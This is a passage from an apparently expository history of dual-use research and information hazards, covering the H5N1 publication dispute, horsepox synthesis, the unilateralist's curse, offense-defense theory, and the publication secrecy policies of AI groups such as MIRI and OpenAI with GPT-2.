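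In 2007 the board proposed a way to oversee "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, successive administrations had still not officially responded by late 2011. The government therefore had no general policy for handling the board's most difficult case.

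### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two groups with American funding investigated this, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research.

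Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts. On 12 October eight members received copies by courier, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy the copies afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the rest of the 22 voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers soon joined the review, and the group deliberated for five and a half weeks.

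The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The government passed this on in December. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the request unprecedented. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding, and Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. Santini (2011) reported in *US official says bird flu limits not 'censorship'* that Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, denied that the request was censorship. *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012) reports that two Georgetown University professors, John Kraemer and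 Lawrence Gostin, argued that the request did not violate the First Amendment, although they would have preferred a process run by research organisations.

The board was recommending an existence disclosure, so that health officials everywhere would know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Withholding the details would have hindered a less skilled group more than a leading influenza laboratory. Both research teams had used well-known techniques, as the board later acknowledged, and had succeeded at about the same time, so another leading laboratory could probably have repeated the work once it knew that the work had succeeded.

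### No way to share the details selectively

The editors of *Science* and *Nature* would consider removing details from the bird flu papers only if legitimate researchers could still get the full versions. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, they reserved judgement until the government explained how it would provide that access. NIH had promised "secure access" for people with a legitimate need, but no such system existed.

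Deciding who had a legitimate need was partly a diplomatic problem. Earlier in 2011, countries had agreed to share samples of dangerous influenza viruses in return for a share of the benefits from research on them. *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012), from the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, records the World Health Organization's (WHO) concern that the new studies could undermine this agreement. A country that had supplied viruses might reasonably have objected if American officials could withhold the findings from it.

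Export control law also penalised scientists for limiting distribution. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but only while scientists share the results freely. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch export controls applied. WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reported that the researchers could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues abroad, and that even the board's next meeting on the papers required special export licences. Alice Gast, who had recently co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, told WUTC (2012) that export controls become more complex when they apply to information instead of equipment. NSDD-189 and the Fink committee had opposed any category between open and classified, which protected scientists from vague restrictions but left them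 without rules for a result that perhaps a few hundred people ought to see.

In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments meant to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They later extended it until the following January. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the WHO, called for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to review revised versions of both papers.

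### The board reverses itself

The board met on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

The majority gave their reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They no longer thought the papers would let anyone cause harm in the near future, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. MDedge's *US biosecurity board synchs WHO H5N1 flu papers* reports that Fouchier had said in February that his virus was less transmissible and less dangerous than press reports had suggested. It had killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. The majority also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials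 judge which viruses circulating in animals deserved attention. And they feared that other countries would cooperate less on influenza if the United States seemed to be hoarding useful information.

The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They read the data as showing that the virus spread between ferrets and was still about as dangerous as the original, which they noted was highly lethal in people. They also doubted that publication would help much with surveillance. A virus in nature might evolve differently from the one in the laboratory, so watching for the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They were less worried by Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

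Scientists outside the meeting also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. The fatality rate among confirmed cases was 59%. The virologist Peter Palese argued that this was too high because officials counted only people sick enough to go to hospital. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, and his colleague Nicholas Kelley replied that the evidence supported the WHO's figures of 30% to 80%. Even if Palese was right, the research was not harmless, because a virus that infected two billion people and killed only 2% of them would kill 40 million.

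It is hard to tell how much the new evidence changed the vote, because limited distribution was no longer a workable alternative to full publication. Officials told the board in March that they had not yet found a way to share the details securely. Board member Ken Berns says more bluntly in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take on the job. Osterholm accused NIH of slanting the meeting's agenda and "kicking the can down the road". NIH rejected the charge and said that it had sent members a draft agenda and received no comments from him, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. The board's second vote is therefore weaker evidence that the papers were safe than it would have been if members could still have chosen limited distribution.

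The government accepted the board's advice in April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper, but such an attack would be very rare in any case, so its absence is weak evidence about the risk.

### Why review at publication comes late

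The Fink committee had warned that scientists may already have told colleagues about their work or presented early results at meetings by the time they submit a paper. In the H5N1 case, two research teams, the audience in Malta, and the journals' editors knew the main result by October 2011. More than forty other people then received the manuscripts during the review. The modified viruses already existed, so withholding the papers would not have reduced the risk of an accident.

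Late review also comes when the authors have the most to lose, because they have spent years on the work and their careers depend on publishing it. They lose much less if an agency declines to fund a proposal. In March 2012, the board similarly said that officials should deal with such concerns early in the research, and that the manuscript stage was far too late to start.

On 29 March the government issued its first general policy on dual-use research. It covered federally funded work that used any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have any of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. If a project met the board's definition of dual-use research of concern, the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. If the plan was inadequate, the agency could refuse funding. Epstein notes that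 the policy would have caught the H5N1 work at the proposal stage. Further rules in 2013, specific to H5N1, allowed funding for such experiments only if the researchers expected to share the results broadly.

The board also tried to define the results that should not be published in the ordinary way. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four warning signs in H5N1 research:

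- the work produces a strain that could do substantial harm
- the harm could come soon
- vaccines, drugs and other defences are inadequate
- a person could misuse the result with little further information and with readily available skills and materials.

The last item is close to the question of whether misuse would be insight-limited once the paper was published. The board admitted that all four items required judgement, and experts could differ widely, as its own 12 to 6 split had shown.

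Early review works only if someone can foresee a dangerous result, which the NSA failed to do with the grant application behind RSA. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued that the results of pathogen research are often unexpected, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess. A discovery in 2013 is a better example of this than Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 experiments, since both of their groups had set out to learn whether the virus could become transmissible.

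### The botulinum toxin without its sequence

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat people exposed to it with antitoxins. Scientists had recognised seven types, A to G, when two papers in 2013 reported an eighth, which they called type H. They reported that its genetic sequence differed substantially from the others and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The toxin came from an existing bacterium, so no reviewer of a research proposal could have predicted it.

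The authors asked the journal to let them publish without the usual deposit of the sequence in a public database. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, they were concerned that the sequence might make it easier for a malicious person to obtain the toxin. The journal agreed and published an explanation alongside the papers. Restricting access was simpler than in the H5N1 case because the authors wanted it and had only one, clearly defined piece of data to withhold.

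*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that the decision to withhold the sequence may also have increased the risk. It could have created an attention hazard, since the papers told readers that a toxin existed for which there was no known treatment. Withholding the sequence also made it harder for other laboratories to check that claim, which turned out to be wrong. According to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, the toxin was a hybrid that resembled types F and A, and the antitoxin against type A neutralised it. The scientists' caution was reasonable given what they believed in 2013. But if scientists withhold a result because no defence exists, they also need a quick way for other experts to test whether that is true.

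### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans describing how they had built horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox causes no significant disease in people, but it is related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and the only known stocks of variola are in secure laboratories in Russia and the United States. Guarding those stocks protects the world only as long as nobody can make the virus without them. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to assemble variola.

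Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the horsepox work at the University of Alberta in Canada as a possible step toward a safer smallpox vaccine. The 2012 policy did not apply because no federal money was involved. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the horsepox paper had made smallpox technically easier to produce, and that its benefits did not justify this. He called for more transparency and stronger oversight of research that increases the risk of a pandemic.

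Noyce and Evans replied that synthetic biology had already made it unsafe to rely on guarded stocks, since other scientists had rebuilt poliovirus years earlier. They saw their paper as evidence that probably any virus could now be synthesized. On this view, secrecy would have hidden a weakness that governments needed to know about. But governments could have learned of the weakness from an announcement that the synthesis had worked, without the method. Tonix had announced its horsepox vaccine in March 2017, ten months before the paper came out.

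DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, thought that publishing the details might give additional instruction only to experienced people, because much of the information was already in the scientific literature. A novice would lack the tacit knowledge to follow the details. This limits the danger but is only partly reassuring, because experienced people are also the most likely to succeed in making smallpox. The limit may also weaken with time, as companies sell longer pieces of DNA and turn difficult laboratory steps into kits.

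## 2009 to 2020: theories of when publishing does harm

Both sides in the horsepox dispute agreed that the method could also produce smallpox. They disagreed about how much the paper would help someone make it, and whether governments needed the warning. Physicists, cryptographers and influenza researchers had already argued about similar questions, mostly without referring to one another. From about 2009, philosophers and social scientists looked for principles that would apply in any field.

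Bostrom drafted a paper that year surveying and classifying information hazards, the risks of true information. He thought people overlook these risks because they are subtler than physical threats. He did not estimate how common or serious they are, and a long list of harms without a matching list of benefits may make secrecy look more attractive than it is.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that whenever any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member ends up deciding for everyone. In its invented example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

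Suppose that N researchers have the same result, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them considers the question honestly, but has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 researchers each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 64%. The last column of the table shows the individual error rate that would keep that chance at 5%.

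| Researchers | Chance that someone publishes, if each errs 5% of the time | Error rate needed to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% |

None of the researchers in this model is selfish or biased towards publishing. Their estimates are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the group acts on the most optimistic one.

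The chance that someone wrongly publishes depends on how harmful publication would be. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate equals the true value of acting plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance that anyone acts is less than 3% even with 20 people. The curse therefore matters most for findings whose harm is modest compared with the experts' uncertainty about it.

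Independence is again a doubtful assumption. If all 20 researchers had read the same papers and always made the same judgment, the chance of publication would stay at 5%. Real groups probably fall in between. The model also leaves out the wish for credit, which makes publication more likely.

The paper's clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons and at first decided to tell nobody. His silence did little to keep the finding secret, because the French group published it that March.

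### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone, and who care about the common good, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The obvious first step is to compare evidence and reasoning with the others, but a researcher may not know who else has the result, and telling them about it may be the disclosure in dispute. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

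A researcher who can't consult anyone can borrow a technique from auctions. The winning bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's worth, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, the researcher can reason that her decision matters only if everyone else with the result has chosen silence, which is evidence that she is too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a case where the true values of possible actions vary as much as people's errors about them. A person on her own should act if her estimate is above zero, but each person in a group of two should act only if hers is above 0.54, and in a group of four, above 1. The researcher therefore has to guess the size of the group, and she can be badly wrong, as the French and Fermi were in 1939 when they both thought that laboratories everywhere were doing their experiment.

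The researcher can also keep her opinion but let the group decide, by following an existing law or custom, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. If five researchers vote and each errs 5% of the time, a majority will wrongly favour publication in about 0.1% of cases. The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA experiments until the Asilomar meeting deferred to a group in this way. National laws help less when several countries have the same finding, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

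It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among virologists able to make H5N1 more transmissible would leave out anyone who chose not to learn how because they thought the work too dangerous. It would also leave out the public, who would bear most of the risk.

### When deference silences a warning

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and admit that universal conformity might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, emphasizes that admission.

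They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Scholars in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that the curse helped by offsetting this. Modern science rewards originality, so it may no longer need that correction. The first reply is weak, because people also forget warnings that nobody gave. The last is more plausible for academic science than for companies and government agencies, where an employee who speaks out can still lose her job.

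A group can also withhold too much. Suppose that publication would do good, but 20 reviewers must all approve it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. By the same formula, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote protects against both kinds of mistake, so it is a better model for a review board than letting any member veto a paper.

### Who gains more from a publication

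*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing a finding would do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, ask whether publication would help people who want to misuse the finding more than it helps people trying to stop them. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a paper could be bad for security and still be worth publishing.

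On the attackers' side, they first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from one another. If so, publication does little extra harm. But they reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could make that excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice when a body such as Breit's wartime committee can get the field to act together. Without such coordination, a group that follows the advice may give up the credit without protecting anyone, as Joliot-Curie feared.

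Attackers must also come across the paper and understand it, and it must contain most of what they still need. Even research on defence can help them, since the design of a detection system may show how to evade it.

The people who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is widest when only a few brilliant people could make the finding but almost anyone could use it, which is the extreme case of an insight-limited project. Different parts of a publication also help different readers. In AI, a new idea may be most useful to a strong group that had nearly reached it, while code helps less skilled programmers and a finished model helps people who could not afford to train one.

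Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. A warning adds little if a technology has only one obvious misuse, because defenders probably know about it already, but learning about a weakness is more valuable when a system has many hidden ones. A publication may also prompt more people to work on a defence, which helps only if a defence is possible and people can put it in place.

Software flaws do well on these last two points because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. Mechanical locks do worse. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of his own field. Uranium enrichment does worse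 still. If someone had published the methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities, and the methods would not have helped either country shelter its people from an attack.

The framework has no weights or numbers, so two people can apply it and reach opposite conclusions. The US biosecurity board, for example, split partly over whether knowing the H5N1 mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous viruses. The framework includes this among the questions the board had to answer, but only evidence about disease surveillance could settle it.

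### Why AI might differ from software

When AI researchers began to argue in 2019 about whether to release systems that write convincing text, many borrowed their reasoning from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe think much of that reasoning does not apply to AI. AI systems do things that normally take human intelligence, such as talking and writing, so people can use them to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case that year, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software patch cannot fix. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing things that are true.

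Attackers can get around AI systems that detect AI-generated content, a commonly proposed defense, by testing their output against a detector and keeping whatever gets through. Grover's developers, whose system generates fake news articles, found that the articles that passed their detector were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained it on many of them. A detector for faked voices would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes mistake real voices for fakes.

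Shevlane and Dafoe also suspect that defenders learn less from publication than attackers do. Some of the main defenders are large technology companies, such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably discover the insight without it. Some governments that spread disinformation may be able to as well, but most other attackers could not. They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security. They advise researchers to judge a whole line of work, because a harmless early version may lead to a harmful one. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

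The argument is convincing for impersonation and disinformation, the misuses that worried people most in 2019. It is less convincing for AI systems that find flaws in software, because the owners can patch those flaws once they know about them. Here the comparison with software security holds better than Shevlane and Dafoe expected for AI in general, although volunteer maintainers may not be able to patch flaws fast enough.

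### What rivals know about each other

The framework separates attackers from defenders, but in a race to build a dangerous technology, any competitor might cause a disaster by being careless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how this danger depends on what competitors know about each other. The Centre for the Governance of AI published an earlier version, focused on AI, as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

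Two states compete. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead in performance counts compared with luck. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1, and over 99% when m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the enmity between the two states.

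Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, which they call private information, each knows only its own. In the third, public information, each knows both. They find that:

- more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory
- ignorance of both capabilities is always at least as safe as private information
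- public information is safer than private information when luck matters a lot, and more dangerous when the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter rivals.

Public information has mixed effects because it can reveal either a wide gap in capability or a narrow one. If the gap is wide, the state that is behind has little reason to take risks, and the leader can be careful. If it is narrow, both take more risks. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 lets the leader be perfectly safe, but a lead of 0.09 cuts its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier modeled only this extreme case, and found that public information was the more dangerous kind when enmity was high. In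 one example where luck matters more, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the order reverses when m falls below about 6.

They also consider races in which carelessness by the loser, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. States then invest less in safety, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

The historical cases illustrate these results but do not test them. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. By contrast, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind, so it hurried and launched its own within four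 months.

The model applies most directly to announcements about progress, but it leaves out one of their main effects, which is helping a rival catch up. It treats each state's capability as fixed, so neither can learn from the other's success. Revealing that a capability exists can help a rival, and publishing the method can help it more. If that narrows a wide gap to a small one late in a decisive race, the model implies that the race will become more dangerous.

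### The case for openness

These theories mostly concern the harm that publishing can do. Decades earlier, Arthur Kantrowitz, a scientist at Dartmouth College, had argued that secrecy harms the society that practises it more than openness does. His essay *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz 1989) takes its title from Niels Bohr's remark that openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz conceded that openness also strengthens adversaries by giving them information, but he thought that an open society gains more than it gives away.

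One reason is that secret projects lose the help of outsiders, who might spot a mistake or suggest a better method. Insiders cannot appeal to independent experts, so they tend to settle technical disputes by rank and politics. Kantrowitz thought this did the most harm to ambitious projects, which usually have to abandon several wrong approaches before they succeed. The German graphite programme fits his description well, since Bothe apparently never heard directly of Hanle's finding about boron.

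Secrecy also hides waste and failure from anyone who might object. Officials can protect a bad decision by classifying the evidence, and people who learn to work this way carry the habit into the next project. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well in an emergency, because a society that has been open until then still has honest institutions and capable scientists, and the emergency discourages people from abusing secrecy for their own ends. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project. On his account, the benefits come early and the damage builds up gradually. If the damage is also harder to see than the benefits, officials may keep the secrecy long after it stops helping.

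Kantrowitz gave few examples, and critics have found several counterexamples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without falling behind. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline, and GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before any university did. Openness can also give enemies ideas. Al-Qaeda's leaders reportedly became interested in biological weapons after hearing American officials worry about them.

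The main disagreement is whether the harm from secrecy grows with time. If it does, every secret programme eventually does more harm than good. If the harm stays roughly constant, a government could reasonably keep a valuable secret for as long as the benefits exceed the harm. The record of long-lived agencies does not settle this, because their budgets also changed and they can conceal their failures. Kantrowitz's claim of steady decay is therefore unproven, but his point about losing outside criticism has good support from wartime research.

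Kantrowitz also defined openness narrowly, as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". A government could be open in this sense and still withhold many data hazards. Citizens deciding whether to fund research on dangerous viruses need to know what the research is for, what it has found in general terms and how often laboratories have accidents, but they rarely need a genetic sequence. Idea hazards are harder to withhold under this definition, because the public may be unable to debate a danger without learning the idea.

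In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness, including openness about source code, data, safety techniques and goals. He thought more openness in AI would probably be good for society in the short term. He found the longer-term effects complex, and thought judging them might depend on how much weight one gives to future generations.

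### Telling the defenders

A middle course between secrecy and publication is to release information in whatever way most helps defenders relative to attackers. Often that means publishing everything, for instance when attackers already know the finding or could not use it, or when nobody can reach the defenders privately. In other cases it means telling only some people. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws is the most familiar example.

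Researchers can also choose what they release. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that AI researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those, while sharing riskier material only with other scientists. A warning can often reach the people who can act on it without being made public, which answers part of the objection about silenced warnings. A private warning would not have helped Ellsberg, because the officials he might have warned were keeping the secret.

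For selective disclosure to work, someone must decide who the defenders are and have a safe way to reach them. The cryptographers of the 1970s and the NSA would have disagreed about who the defenders were, and the US government could not provide a safe way to share the H5N1 papers with defenders. Defenders who share only with one another may also learn more slowly than attackers who trade techniques freely.

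Each additional recipient might pass the information on, so the formula for the unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 100 people receive a finding and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it gets out is 63%. A few spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb.

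## 2018 to 2023: AI research groups that chose not to publish

AI researchers usually publish quickly, and many post their papers online before peer review. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would withhold most of its results. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, it was the first AI group to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the decision would at least give other researchers evidence about what happens when a group withholds its work. Over the next five years several more groups wrote their own rules, though no law required them to.

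### MIRI's closed research

MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It believed that AI smarter than humans would probably cause a catastrophe unless researchers solved this problem first. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained a new policy of keeping results inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

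MIRI was looking for new basic concepts. Most modern AI systems are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. People cannot easily tell what the finished network is doing, and MIRI wanted foundations that people could understand from the start.

Soares's main worry was that nobody could foresee what such a concept would lead to, and he illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method guards against rounding errors but does not make the computer faster, so it would not help anyone build a more powerful AI system. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot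 sort photographs of cats by itself and a programmer can write software that does so while hardly thinking about probability.

MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Soares thought it could take years to find out which, so he favoured long delays before publishing. He conceded that this mattered less if existing methods were about to produce very powerful AI, because new concepts would then have little time to influence anyone.

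If researchers can't foresee the harm an idea will do, they probably can't foresee all the good either. A group that releases only results with a specific expected benefit will therefore also withhold ideas that would have helped safety in ways nobody predicted.

Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's own researchers think. They had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where conversations would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Soares's claim is plausible, but the evidence came from people who knew what the private rooms were for, and it doesn't show that their ideas got better.

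Soares added that early ideas were of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations, and that MIRI's work was still at the same stage as Faraday's notes. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his work inside his own laboratory, someone there would have had to find them.

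Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, and donors would see less of the work they funded. Outside scientists would be less able to suggest ideas or correct mistakes, and alignment researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their work. If MIRI released a result later, others would also have less time to build on it and would be more likely to rediscover it needlessly. He still thought the policy would make MIRI's research faster overall.

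MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main private project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly. MIRI still kept most of its other research private but published some mathematical work on agents and reasoning.

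In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments had become more willing to listen. In an online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a donor complained that MIRI had hidden most of its work and asked for a list of what it had produced. A MIRI employee replied that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

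It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the failure, since ambitious research often fails when it is public too. The policy makes the question harder to answer because, without the details, outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. Without them, another group could also spend years on the same approach. Nobody is known to have used MIRI's private results to build more powerful AI, but a failed project may have contained little worth stealing.

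### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, the organisation where Clark worked, had said in its charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network that writes by predicting the next word in a text. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a news story convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam on a large scale.

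OpenAI published a paper and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training code and data. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and objected that they could not check its claims.

OpenAI's secret was the finished GPT-2 model more than an insight. OpenAI explained in its paper that it had taken a known design, made it larger and trained it on more text. Anyone who wanted to copy GPT-2 knew that the approach worked and roughly how, but still needed the data, engineering skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing power.

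OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and a third version, about half the size of the full model, on 20 August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His model later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

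The restraint ended two days after OpenAI's August release, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The full model had been unavailable to the public for just over six months. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, the group most willing to publish decided the outcome for all of them.

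OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version released in August (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low a rate to rely on the detector alone.

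The outside studies and the detector are the best evidence that delaying the full release of GPT-2 was useful, because researchers could examine the smaller versions before the largest one was public. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, because it may mean that the delay worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody was looking in the right places.

### Conjecture's labels and access lists

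Leahy later helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and released open language models, and then Conjecture, an alignment company in London. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is the most detailed set of secrecy rules published by any alignment group of the period. It covers information that could make AI systems more capable, and aims to stop employees from leaking it by accident. It leaves protection against spies to other policies.

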